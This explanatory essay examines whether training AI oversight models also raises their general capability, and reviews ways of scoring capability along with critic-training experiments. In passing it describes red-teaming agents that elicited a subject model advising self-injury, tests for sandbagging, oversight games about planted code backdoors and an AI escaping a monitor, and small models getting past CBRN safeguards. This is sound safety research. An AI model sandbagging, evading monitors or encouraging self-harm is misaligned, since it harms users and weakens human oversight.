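# Measuring whether training an AI model for oversight also raises its general capability

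## Oversight models and why their general capability matters

An oversight model is an AI model trained to help people inspect, judge, explain or predict the behaviour of other AI systems. The system it examines is called the subject model. This help has become useful because large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, produce more text than anyone can read, and their internal computations use numbers with no labels. Some oversight models search for prompts that make a subject model misbehave, some put its internal signals into words, and some, like the observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), estimate the probability that an assistant model showed a given behaviour.

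A model's general capability is roughly how well it does across many kinds of task, such as reasoning, programming, planning or persuading people. If training a model for oversight also made it better at these tasks, safety researchers would be building stronger AI systems as a by-product of safety work. Some of them hope to avoid this by training models that become very good at oversight and at little else.

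### Two oversight models at work

Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory launched in October 2024, trains models to find unwanted behaviour before users do. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025), a talk by one of its founders, describes these "investigator agents". A researcher first writes a rubric, a precise description of the behaviour to look for. The investigator then writes a prompt, the subject model answers it, and a judge (usually another language model) checks the answer against the rubric. The verdict is used as the investigator's reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and shifts towards whatever scored well. In one of Schwettmann's examples, the investigator wrote as a depressed user, and the subject model, Qwen, advised that user to injure themselves.

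Behaviour that rare creates a difficulty for training. Almost every attempt scores zero, and a long run of zeros gives the investigator no hint about which way to move. Transluce's answer is a quantity that it calls the propensity bound. The investigator proposes a response as well as a prompt, and earns credit for how probable the subject model finds that response. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a research plan of July 2026, gives the quantity as the average, over the investigator's proposals, of

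log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) + λ · J(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, p is the probability that the subject model would give that response, and q is the probability that the investigator proposed it. J is the judge's score, and λ sets how much that score counts. The p term penalises responses that the subject would hardly ever produce, and the q term rewards variety over a single lucky find. A prompt that raises the chance of the bad response from one in a billion to one in a million now earns a better overall score, although a tester who only sampled answers would not see the bad response in either case.

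The other example is about neurons inside a language model. A neuron is a unit that outputs a number, its activation, for each piece of text. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out to describe what drives each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). For each neuron, they collected the excerpts of chat and web text to which it responded most strongly, highlighted the relevant words, and asked an "explainer" model for a description.

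To score a description, they gave it to another model, a simulator, which used only the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to excerpts the explainer had not seen. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activations, where 1 is a perfect match. The excerpts included a few random ones so that a description vague enough to fit everything would score lower. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a description listing word fragments containing "ab" or "eb" scored 0.86.

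In both tasks, answers are hard to find but easy to check. An investigator may need many attempts to discover a harmful prompt, but a judge only has to read the result. Describing a neuron correctly takes insight, but a calculation can test whether a proposed description is right. Developers can therefore produce training signals automatically and in bulk, without paying people to label examples. Training in mathematics and programming has also relied on answers being easier to check than to find.

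Signals that are easy to collect can mislead, though. Choi and colleagues warn that their simulator, which they had trained for the job, might have learned patterns that people cannot follow, and so might favour descriptions that mean little to a human reader. They therefore repeated one comparison with a larger simulator that had received no such training. Machine-written descriptions had averaged 0.61 with the trained simulator, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. These averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34 with the larger simulator. The machine-written descriptions still scored higher, but the machine had 25 descriptions per neuron to choose from, while the human had about three.

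### The decoupling claim

Early in 2026 Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's co-founder and chief executive, argued that researchers can at least partially decouple oversight from general capability. He reasoned that AI systems have improved fastest where training data is most plentiful, as in programming and mathematics, and that they generate enormous amounts of data about themselves, including transcripts, activations and responses to varied prompts. A laboratory that trains on this data should therefore be able to build a strong overseer without first building a stronger general model. In his view, waiting for ordinary chatbots to become superhuman overseers would take too long, because they will do so only once AI is superhuman across the board.

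He also cares about who can do the overseeing. If good oversight required a frontier model, only frontier companies could provide it, and an independent group would have to join the race to build one. Transluce similarly argues in its appeal to donors that the companies that deploy AI systems also do most of the analysis of them, behind closed doors and with a conflict of interest. It proposes tools that are superhuman at helping people oversee AI, rather than broadly superhuman. An overseer with far fewer parameters than the model it oversees is also less likely to have developed surprising properties of its own, which matters if people will rely on its output.

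Steinhardt cites the neuron work as direct evidence that decoupling is possible. He says that an explainer fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model outperformed GPT-4, a general-purpose model probably ten times its size. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because Choi and colleagues compare the explainer with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4, so the tenfold size difference does not apply.

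GPT-4o-mini was also, in effect, the Llama explainer's teacher. The team sampled 50 descriptions from GPT-4o-mini for each of 2,000 neurons, kept the best, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them. They then sampled 25 descriptions per neuron from the fine-tuned model for 8,000 neurons and fine-tuned the Llama model on the best of these. The Llama model achieved a higher simulation score than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but Choi and colleagues describe this last improvement as much smaller than the one before it.

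Choi and colleagues discuss GPT-4 only in connection with an earlier OpenAI project, which used it to describe neurons in the much older GPT-2 and obtained an average score of 0.151. Their own score was far higher, but they caution that the two projects differed in many ways, including the subject model and the text, any of which could explain part of the gap.

A result from that earlier project suggests that the decoupling is only partial. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the average score rose as the explainer model became more capable. General ability therefore helped models with no special training on the same task at which the small Llama model later did so well. The two findings are compatible, because specialised training can lift a small model past a more general one, and a more general model may still be a better starting point for the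 same training.

### Comparing two models, and comparing one model with itself

The neuron result compares two models on one task. It is encouraging evidence that a small group with a small model can do useful oversight, but it gives no information about whether the Llama model's general capability changed as it learned to describe neurons.

To find out whether oversight training also raised a model's general capability, testers need the starting model, meaning the model before that training. They would give it and the trained model the same tests of, say, programming and planning, and compare the results. Choi and colleagues report no such test, and their purpose did not require one. Their comparison with GPT-4o-mini would have come out the same even if fine-tuning had made their explainer noticeably better or worse at programming.

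The model's general capability probably didn't change much, because short descriptions of 8,000 neurons offer little from which to learn to plan or persuade. But this was a small training run, and the same guess would be less safe for a larger one.

Capability spillover occurs when oversight training causes a model's abilities outside oversight to improve. A trained model can also do better on a test for reasons that have little to do with new ability. Language models often perform below their ability when simply asked to do a task. Elicitation means drawing out an existing ability through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or a little training. A gain is genuine if it remains after testers have elicited the starting model as thoroughly as the trained one.

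The neuron experiments illustrate the difference, though for an oversight skill rather than a general one. Choi and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning would need 150 attempts per neuron to match what the fine-tuned version achieved with 50. Up to that level, training reduced the number of attempts needed. The curves they fitted to the scores level off higher for the fine-tuned model, which suggests that some of the improvement was genuine. But they fitted those curves to 25 attempts or fewer, so the ceiling is an extrapolation.

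### Transluce's plan for a much larger overseer

Transluce's July 2026 plan would take oversight training to a scale at which spillover into general capability is a serious possibility. It centers on expressing questions about a subject model as short computer programs. For example, a program can test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The program has one model generate 20 tasks that fit a description, gives each task to the subject with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation, and has a judge rate the skill of the replies from 0 to 10. It then records whether the labelled replies were worse by more than 1.5 points on average. During training, the overseer is given the program and the result that the gap exceeded 1.5 points, and has to predict which task description produced it. An overseer that does this well can show people where to look for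 sandbagging.

Transluce proposes to have an AI assistant write about 100,000 such programs, drawing on about 10,000 machine-learning papers, and to run each program on about 10,000 inputs. That would produce roughly a billion records and a trillion tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), which Transluce compares to the amount of data developers use to train models with tens of billions of parameters from scratch. Transluce argues that this training data can never be wrong, because the outputs are recorded from running the programs. The records would correctly show what each program produced, but a judge's rating may not capture "technical skill" even when it is recorded correctly.

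After this phase comes reinforcement learning, in which the overseer reasons over several rounds, submits proposals and receives feedback on them. A final phase teaches it to turn ordinary questions into programs and explain them. The plan sets out what should happen along the way:

| Stage | Scale | Signs of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate oversight tasks | About 10,000 training sequences; 1 to 8 billion parameters | Prediction improves on unseen examples; success at easy, then medium, elicitation tasks rises |
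| 2. About 100 tasks together | About 100,000 sequences; 8 to 30 billion parameters | Training on many tasks improves results on individual ones |
| 3. Tasks without fine-tuning | 1 to 10 million sequences; 30 to 100 billion parameters | The overseer beats several baselines, then its own stage 1 results |
| 4. Reinforcement learning on elicitation | No size given | Results approach those of evolutionary search with the same computing budget |
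| 5. Reinforcement learning across task families | No size given | Broad training beats training on any single family |
| Final training as an assistant | No size given | Earlier oversight scores hold up; programs run; human raters find them accurate |

All of these criteria measure skill at oversight or transfer from one oversight task to another. None compares the overseer's programming, planning or persuasion skills with those of the starting model. One criterion is called "capabilities preserved", but it means only that performance on the oversight evaluations from stages 2 to 4 does not decline. To preserve those oversight skills, Transluce suggests methods that include penalising the model for drifting from the weights it had before the final phase. The model has already been trained on the oversight corpus by then, so the penalty would not limit any change in general capability that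 the corpus had caused.

The plan also leaves open whether the overseer would start from an existing model or be trained from scratch. If it were trained from scratch, there would be no starting model to compare it with, so anyone testing for spillover would need a substitute, such as a model of the same size trained on an equal amount of ordinary text.

There are two reasons to run the comparison. First, the training material consists of code and the results of machine-learning experiments, and the ability to predict such results is useful for building AI as well as for checking it. Second, stages 2, 3 and 5 of the plan succeed only if practice on some tasks improves performance on others, and nothing in the plan shows that this transfer would be limited to oversight tasks.

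Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, expects overseers of this kind to generalise only a little from questions that developers can train on, such as what a model will reply to a given input, to questions that they cannot, such as when a model sandbags for malicious reasons. He thinks their main use would be to make automated audits perhaps a hundred times cheaper. If he is right, large spillover into general capability also looks less likely, because the overseer would have learned less than its builders hoped.

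In *Oversight Foundation Models*, a talk given on 1 September, Steinhardt (2026) announced initial results that included overseers with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, eleven times the largest size in the July plan, and measurements of how performance on behaviour elicitation grows with scale. The argument that a small overseer is less likely to behave unexpectedly offers little support for models that large.

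### What large or negligible spillover would mean

If spillover were large, builders would have to treat an overseer as a new and stronger AI system. They would need to test it for dangerous abilities, guard its weights against theft, restrict who could use it and monitor what it did. Small independent groups, which decoupling should help most, are the least likely to have the money and security staff for this. Openness would also become harder to defend. Choi and colleagues published the weights of their neuron explainer, which is an easy decision for a narrow 8-billion-parameter model but would be much harder for a model that had grown more capable in ways nobody had measured. Even publishing the training recipe could help others build stronger systems.

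If oversight training had a negligible effect on general capability, much of what testers already knew about the starting model's general abilities would still hold for the trained one. Laboratories could then scale up oversight training and share the results with less worry about adding to the risks they meant to reduce.

Some precautions would still be necessary even then, because some oversight skills are themselves hazardous. Transluce says that its specialised small models found ways past the safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics in every frontier system it tested. Auditors want this ability, but attackers would want it too. A model could have it even if it scored no higher than its starting model on any test of general capability.

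## Ways to define and score general capability

To tell whether oversight training changed a model's general capability, testers first have to express that capability as one or more numbers. They nearly always start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The definitions below combine benchmark results in different ways, and the choice of definition can determine whether testers conclude that capability changed.

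An overseer trained largely on code might score 70% on a code-reading benchmark where its starting model scored 50%, while its scores on nine other benchmarks stay the same. Depending on the definition of general capability, this model has become slightly more capable overall, matches a model that cost many times as much to train, or has improved only at reading code.

### A plain average of benchmarks

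The simplest method is to run both models on the same benchmarks, average each model's percentage scores and subtract one average from the other. In the example, the average rises by 2 points. The method needs no data about other models, and anyone can repeat the calculation. This makes it convenient for a laboratory that tests a model repeatedly during training, since staff can spot a sudden jump or fall and investigate it.

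An average score across ten benchmarks is a poor measure of what training changed. A model that gained 2 points on each benchmark would show the same rise as one that gained 20 points on code alone. Losses also cancel gains, so a model that gained 20 points on code and lost 20 on long documents would appear unchanged.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, point out that a 5% improvement on one benchmark may reflect a larger gain in capability than 5% on another. If the starting model already scores 98% on a benchmark, its score can hardly rise, even if its capability improves. The choice of benchmarks also determines how much each skill counts, even if nobody chose those weights deliberately. If three of the ten tests involve programming, programming makes up 30% of "general capability".

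### The first principal component

Principal component analysis takes its weights from data on many models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used it to build what they call a capabilities score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and reasoning, and arranged them in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that an easy benchmark and a hard one would count in the same units. Then they looked for the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differed most:

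capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The squared weights add up to 1. This single sum captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and, in a separate analysis, 78.3% among 27 base models, which had not yet had chat training. The scores of the chat models that Ren and colleagues list run from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

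Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. For each safety benchmark, they compared its ranking of the models with the ranking by capabilities score. MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences, had a rank correlation of 78.7%, where 100% would mean the same order. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a general improvement as progress on safety. The same check would suit a new oversight benchmark, because a high score on a test that merely ranks models by general capability is weak evidence of any special skill at oversight.

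Later analyses also find one dominant dimension, though the share of variance it explains depends on the data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a closely related method to 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component explained 79.4% across 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting).

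The share was only about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The analysis also found a second, much weaker component. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title.

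To compare a trained model with its starting model, testers would apply the benchmark weights and rescaling derived from the reference models to both. The weights in such analyses tend to be positive and of similar size. Epoch AI's weights for its first component, for example, lie between 0.19 and 0.30. The score therefore behaves much like an average of rescaled results, and it likewise can't distinguish a large gain on one benchmark from small gains on many. With 12 equal weights, each would be about 0.29. A gain of two standard deviations on one benchmark would raise the score by 0.58, and so would a gain of one-sixth of a standard deviation on all twelve.

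### A latent ability score

Item-response theory comes from educational testing. It treats ability as a hidden quantity and estimates it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question (the "item"), and a is how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

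On three items with a = 1 and difficulties (b) of −1, 0 and 1, a model with θ = 0 answers correctly 73%, 50% and 27% of the time. If training raises θ to 0.5, it answers correctly 82%, 62% and 38% of the time. The same gain in ability therefore raises accuracy by 9 points on the easy item, 12 on the middle one and 11 on the hard one. On a very easy item with b = −4, it would raise accuracy by less than 1 point. The formula has an advantage over plain percentages because it accounts for how little room a nearly perfect score has to rise.

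The formula also assumes a model's ability is the same for every item. Suppose half the items in a test are about code and half are not, with the same three difficulties in each half. Oversight training raises the model's ability on the code items from 0 to 1 and leaves its ability on the other items at 0. When a = 1 for all items, the best-fitting single θ is the value that predicts the correct total number of right answers, which is 0.48 in this example.

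| Item difficulty | Starting model | Even gain (θ = 0.5) | Code-only gain: code items | Code-only gain: other items | What a single θ of 0.48 predicts for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 82% | 88% | 73% | 81% |
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 73% | 50% | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 27% | 37% |

θ alone would show almost the same improvement for the model that gained evenly and the model that gained on code alone. For the second model, θ predicts scores 7 to 13 points too low on code items and 8 to 12 points too high on everything else. The estimate also depends on the mix of items. The second model's θ would rise by about 0.10 if one item in ten were about code and by about 0.89 if nine in ten were, even though its abilities would be the same in both cases.

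Two groups with the same overall ability may perform differently on the same test item, which testing specialists call differential item functioning. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) raises this as a problem for language models, whose designs and training differ so much that the same question may not measure the same thing in all of them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives an example close to oversight training. The paper calls it absurd to claim that fine-tuning a model on legal questions would raise its "general intelligence", and concludes that benchmark scores may no longer be comparable between models with different fine-tuning.

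Uneven gains also seem to follow a pattern. According to *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), independent reinforcement-learning runs tend to fix the same problems, and these problems depend on the base model. Testers who keep the result for every item can look for such patterns, which a single θ would hide.

The best-known ability score for language models applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a benchmark score as

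score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped function used above, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. They fitted these quantities to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that never took the same test can then share a scale, provided that enough other models link their tests together. The scale also covers a much longer period than any single benchmark, since most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. GPT-4o comes out at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

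The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates continually, places models on a single scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The index is a good way to compare a released model with others, but it needs adapting to compare a model before and after training. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's score can shift when new data arrive, even if the model hasn't changed. Testers would have to freeze the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, then run the same benchmarks on the model before and after training. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

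Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that a single number can describe a model's capability, but acknowledge that it can't do so fully. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Using benchmark averages is another weakness, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Averages also hide any gain limited to one kind of question within a benchmark.

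### Compute-equivalent gain

A rise of 0.1 in a latent score means little to someone deciding whether to release a model. Davidson and colleagues proposed a more tangible unit for improvements made after a model's main training run. They ask how much extra training compute, meaning the calculations spent on training, would have produced the same improvement. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
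2. Measure its performance with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to perform equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the enhanced model performs as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results, which often supported only a lower bound. Toolformer, for instance, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Its gain on those benchmarks was therefore more than 20.

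The unit is most useful for judging what a training recipe would be worth to others. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so a high gain means someone who copied the recipe could skip much expensive training. The unit is also useful for discussing rules that classify models by training compute.

However, each gain applies to only one benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following, more than 130 on some other language tasks, and none on many others. A gain in the thousands means that extra compute was a very inefficient way to improve at following instructions, not that InstructGPT had become thousands of times more capable overall. The overseer that improved only at reading code might have a gain of 20 on the code benchmark, but its gain on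 the other nine would be 1.

One of their cases involves a verifier, a model trained to judge answers rather than produce them. For each mathematics problem, it rated 100 candidate solutions and submitted the best. This gave a gain of more than 26 but took about 200 times as much computation per answer. The solver and verifier achieved that gain together, and the verifier may not have become any better at solving mathematics problems itself. Testers therefore have to decide whether to measure an overseer alone or as part of such a team.

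Ho and colleagues' capability score offers a way to avoid depending on one benchmark. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, they expect capability to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k · log F + constant

They used this relation to estimate how quickly training methods improve. It also implies that a gain of ΔC is equivalent to multiplying training compute by exp(ΔC / k). Their estimates of k were 0.20 for the LLaMA 2 family, 0.18 for the original LLaMA family and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. A gain of 0.3, about a third of the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-5, would therefore be equivalent to 4.5 times the compute using the LLaMA 2 estimate and 12 times using the LLaMA 3.1 estimate. This makes the conversion rough even when the capability score is exact. The conversion also assumes that a single number can describe what changed, which is doubtful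 after narrow training.

### A profile of separate abilities

Testers can also score each ability separately instead of combining the scores into one number. They list the abilities that matter, choose a test for each, and set a threshold for each before they see the results. For an overseer, the list might include programming, planning, persuasion and cyberattack skills. The threshold can be a limit on the change from the starting model, or an absolute level at which some precaution becomes necessary. These two kinds of threshold can give different results, because a model that starts just below a dangerous level may cross it after a very small gain, while another may improve a great deal and remain far below it.

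*CapTrack* (2026) mainly studies forgetting, the loss of abilities during further training. Its heat maps have a row for each combination of model and training method and a column for each measure, and they show which abilities rose or fell relative to the original model. The effects differed between models, even within one family, and a single total score would have hidden those differences.

Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index. All use the same scale, so a model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. The mathematics and software engineering scores reuse benchmarks from the general index, and Epoch AI will calculate a field's score from as few as two benchmarks.

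When one factor explains most of the variation between models, a profile carries some information about how they differ that a total lacks, but not much. Zhu tested this by hiding each of four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work and predicting its results from the other eleven benchmarks, summarised as either one factor or three. With linear prediction methods, three factors did better, lowering the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. The usual statistical rules for choosing the number of factors would also have kept just one.

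A profile also has drawbacks. It doesn't show how much more capable the model has become overall, and it misses any ability that nobody thought to list. A profile that tests twenty abilities separately is also likely to show a few apparent changes through sampling error alone. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, report substantial measurement noise even in aggregate leaderboard scores.

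### Differences between models and changes within one model

Principal components and latent scores are calculated from differences between models. Epoch AI finds that the typical correlation is 0.68 between two benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between two from the same category. A correlation of 0.68 implies that a model scoring one standard deviation higher than another in programming will, on average, score about two-thirds of one higher in other fields. We can safely expect training that raises a model's programming score to raise its other scores in the same proportion only if the training changes whatever makes models differ.

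Much of the difference in capability between models comes from their size and age. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. Model size accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor. When he removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu studied recent commercial models, whose sizes are mostly secret, and used release dates instead. Release date accounted for half the variation in his leading factor, and removing the date trend cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Epoch AI similarly notes that benchmarks with results spread over many years have higher correlations because models built years apart differ on almost any task.

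Much of the correlation between benchmarks comes from differences in models' parameter counts and original training data. Fine-tuning a model into an overseer changes neither. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Similarly, fine-tuning that raises a model's score on one benchmark may not raise its scores on others.

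A correlation of 0.48 remained after Kearns removed the effect of model size, so size explains only part of the correlation. The rest could come from a real link between abilities, or from other differences between developers, such as data quality, that raise many scores at once.

Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do everything. Some models are strong at agentic programming but unexceptional at mathematics, which the essay treats as weak evidence for the contingent world. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, so finding out which is closer to the truth requires training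 a model on a narrow set of tasks and testing it on a wide range of others.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not just the number of abilities. These correlations describe a population, so a single overseer could acquire several new skills without any change in the general factor.

### Oversight skill and general capability across models

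*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) also measures how oversight skill varies with general capability, and a reader could easily take its results as evidence of spillover. It uses four games between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters who argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model plants a hidden flaw in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping.

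From the win rates, Engels and colleagues gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. As a stand-in for general capability, they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They then modelled the rating E in a game as a function of general capability g, in three pieces:

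- E = E₁ when g is at or below g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is at or above g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play the game properly. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general capability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. Engels and colleagues fitted a simpler line where the data showed no plateau.

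The slopes varied with the game. In Debate and Wargames, Guards with higher general ratings did better, while Houdinis with higher ratings did about the same. In Mafia, both roles improved as general ratings rose, but Guards improved faster. In Backdoor Code, general capability helped Houdinis considerably and Guards very little. General capability therefore seems to help with some kinds of oversight much more than with others.

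These experiments compare 14 off-the-shelf models, none of which Engels and colleagues trained for oversight. The resulting curves can help predict how well an ordinary model with a given general rating will oversee another model. They don't show whether training a model to be a better Guard changes its general rating.

Suppose that α is 0.5 and that training raises a model's Guard rating by 100 points. We can infer that its general rating rose by 200 only if the model stayed on the curve, and special training may well lift a model above it. Steinhardt's decoupling claim amounts to a prediction that this can happen. On a plateau, we can't infer the general rating even if the model stayed on the curve, because many levels of general capability go with the same Guard rating.

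Testers would therefore have to measure the trained model's general capability separately. If general capability and the Guard rating rose together as the curve predicts, general improvement could explain the whole gain in oversight.

Chatbot Arena ratings would be a risky way to measure whether oversight training raises general capability. An overseer trained to explain things clearly might win more votes without getting better at solving problems. Engels and colleagues call the ratings imperfect, and Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 62.1% between the ratings and their own capabilities score.

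A high correlation in *Safetywashing* means that models with more general capability tend to score higher on a safety benchmark, but a developer might still raise that score by other means. A low correlation does not guarantee that training for the benchmark will leave everything else unchanged.

### Matching the score to the decision

Each of the five definitions suits a different decision:

| Decision | Suitable score | What to examine with it |
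|---|---|---|
| Whether to interrupt a training run and investigate | Plain average over a fixed set of benchmarks | Each benchmark separately, since gains and losses cancel |
| Whether a new oversight benchmark measures more than general capability | First principal component across many models | Whether the correlation survives after removing the effects of size and release date |
| Where an overseer stands among models that took different tests | Latent ability score | How far its actual results depart from the predicted ones |
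| Whether a published recipe would save others expensive training | Compute-equivalent gain for each benchmark | The benchmarks on which there was no gain |
| Whether to restrict access, guard the weights or repeat safety tests | Profile with a threshold for each ability | Dangerous abilities that are missing from the list |

The profile is the best primary measure of capability spillover, because narrow training is likely to affect abilities unevenly and the precautions a developer might take depend on which ability rose. A latent score with frozen difficulties is a reasonable supplement if the testers also publish how well it fits the trained model.

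The average score of the overseer that improved only at reading code would have risen by 2 points, which few people would find alarming. A profile would show a 20-point rise in that ability, which is useful for building AI systems, and no change in the other nine. The developer would then have to consider whether the rise called for new precautions.

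## Experiments in which training a critic improved its other abilities

Much of the evidence on whether narrow training improves other abilities comes from experiments with critics, which are models trained to judge or comment on answers rather than produce them. Judging answers is a basic oversight skill, and a critic can still answer questions itself, so it is easy to test whether the training also improved its other abilities.

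In most of the experiments below, training a model to judge also made it better at answering. Judging may not explain all of the improvement, because critic training often gives a model extra practice in the subject it is later tested on, and many critics learn from a stronger model's commentary.

### A critic of answers about images

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a critic from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. They used about 40,000 examples, each with an image, a question about it and two answers from different models. A person or a GPT model had marked one answer as better or declared a tie. The team removed GPT's reasons for each verdict from the data so that the critic would have to work out its own.

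The critic wrote down its reasoning, gave a verdict and received the reward

r = 0.9 · r_pref + 0.1 · r_format

Here r_pref is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and r_format is 1 if the critic gives its reasoning and verdict in the required format. Each is 0 otherwise. Training never rewarded the critic for answering questions about images.

The team then tested the critic and its starting model on 26 benchmarks. The overall average rose by 3.1 points, from 54.28 to 57.38, which is the headline relative gain of 5.7%. This average leaves out two tests of computer use but includes two tests of judging, the skill the critic had practised. It also appears to include a hallucination test with scores near 4, although every other score is a percentage.

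Without the judging tests, the average calculated from the published scores is 53.4 for the starting model and 56.4 for the critic, a gain of 3.0 points. Leaving out the hallucination test too makes the gain 3.2 points. Excluding these tests makes little difference to the gain because the printed average for the starting model is slightly too high. Its 24 scores average 54.04.

The critic improved on eight of the nine image-reasoning benchmarks. On MathVision, which contains mathematics problems with pictures, its score rose from 22.1 to 30.6. The exception was Blind, a test of simple visual judgements, where its score fell from 49.3 to 48.2.

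The critic did slightly better than the starting model on computer use. It completed 3.5% of the tasks in OSWorld, which involve operating a desktop computer, compared with 2.7% for the starting model. On Online-Mind2Web, which involves using websites, the score rose from 14.0 to 16.3. With success rates this low, a few tasks could account for the difference.

A comparison with four other models is more informative. Researchers had earlier trained them from the same starting model to solve visual problems, and all four scored zero on OSWorld. Critic training therefore preserved an ability that training on answers had destroyed. But it did not restore that ability in ThinkLite-VL-7B, one of the four, which still scored zero after critic training.

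### Why judging images helped

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement. Comparing answers with a picture may have taught the critic to look more carefully, and the format reward may have taught it to reason before answering. To separate these explanations, they asked the untrained model to reason first and also trained a version rewarded only for format.

| Benchmarks | Starting model | With a prompt to reason first | Trained on format only | Critic |
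|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and general questions (7) | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Image reasoning (9) | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| Charts (4) | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Video (2) | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| Judging (2) | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 |
| All except judging (22; arithmetic) | 53.4 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 |

The starting model's overall average, including the judging tests, was 54.37 with the prompt, almost the same as without it, so the prompt does not explain the gain. Format training added a little more, but about 2.4 of the 3.0 points appeared only when training also rewarded the critic for correct verdicts.

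The pattern across the rows fits the team's explanation. Reasoning first helped with reasoning and video but slightly hurt perception, and only the full critic improved at perception. But comparing answers may have raised the critic's perception scores without teaching it to see better, for example by teaching it to distrust confident descriptions.

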